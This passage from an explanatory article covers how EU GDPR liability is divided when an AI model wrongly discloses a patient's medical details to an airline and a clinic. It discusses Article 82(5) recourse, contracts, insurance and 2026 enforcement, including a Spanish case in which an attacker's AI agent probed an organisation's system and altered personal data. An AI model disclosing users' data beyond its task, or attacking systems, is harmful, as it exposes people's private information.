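| Clinic | 10% | €0 | €300 | €300 |

If the airline has gone bankrupt, the provider may recover only the clinic's €300 and end up paying €2,700. The GDPR doesn't say whether the clinic should then cover some of the airline's share.

This result holds only if both companies were involved in "the same processing". The clinic could argue that its reply to the assistant was a separate operation and was lawful because the patient had authorised it. If the court agreed, the clinic would owe nothing. The two model hosts probably owe nothing, because a processor is liable only if it breaks the GDPR's rules for processors or departs from the controller's lawful instructions.

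The GDPR has no formula for the percentages, so the companies would argue from their records. The provider would try to show that its assistant asked the clinic only for a date, and the airline would point out that it never requested medical details. Neither argument is worth a lawsuit over €1,200. Recourse matters when the same fault has affected many people. If 5,000 patients each received €3,000, the provider would pay €15 million and could claim €6 million from the others. Consumer organisations can bring patients' claims together under the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions.

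### Contracts and insurance

Companies can agree in advance who will bear these costs. In an indemnity, one company promises to reimburse another for certain losses. A liability cap limits what one can claim from the other. Suppose the provider and the airline had capped their liability to each other at €500 per incident. The provider would then recover €500 instead of €900, and its final cost would rise from €1,800 to €2,200.

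The patient would still receive €3,000, because she isn't a party to that contract and her claim comes from the GDPR. She could sue the airline for the full amount, and the airline couldn't use the cap against her. The provider might try to limit its liability in the terms of service she accepted, but a court is unlikely to let a consumer contract take away a right that the regulation gives her, and her sister never accepted any terms.

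Without such a contract, Article 82(5) and national law determine how the companies divide the cost. A provider that wants more certainty could let its assistant send free-text messages only to companies that have already agreed on indemnities.

If the provider is insured, its insurer may pay the patient and then pursue the airline and the clinic in the provider's place. A policy with a deductible of €10,000 wouldn't cover a single award of €3,000, but it could keep the company solvent if 5,000 people claimed. Policies often cover regulators' fines only where national law permits it. Some American insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A provider should therefore check that its policy covers messages its own software sends by mistake as well as attacks by hackers.

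### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public decision or fine over an agent disclosing its user's personal data to another company's agent. Authorities don't publish every case, and investigations often take years, so some may be under way.

In September 2026 the AEPD announced the first notification it had received of a data breach carried out with an AI agent, in *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*. This is the most similar-sounding case, though it differs from the disclosures covered here because the agent belonged to an attacker. The agent logged in to an organisation's system, searched the application for weaknesses by itself, and was then able to change personal data and open invoices. The AEPD stressed that the details came from the organisation's notification and that it had not yet analysed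 them.

The AEPD wants organisations to cover AI-supported attacks explicitly in their risk analyses, according to *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). It also wants them to review their response times, because procedures designed for human attackers may be too slow. The same advice makes sense for an assistant that repeats one mistake across thousands of bookings.

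Ireland's regulator has relied on persuasion so far. In its statement of 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced commitments from technology companies about AI training but no fines, though it said it would take further regulatory action where necessary. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025 as voluntary, separate from formal inquiries, and aimed at influencing products before they reach the European market. This approach may prevent some harmful disclosures, but it produces no published rulings on who is liable when one occurs.

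A wrongful disclosure may lead to a formal case. The DPC expects to see more cases involving agents, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026).
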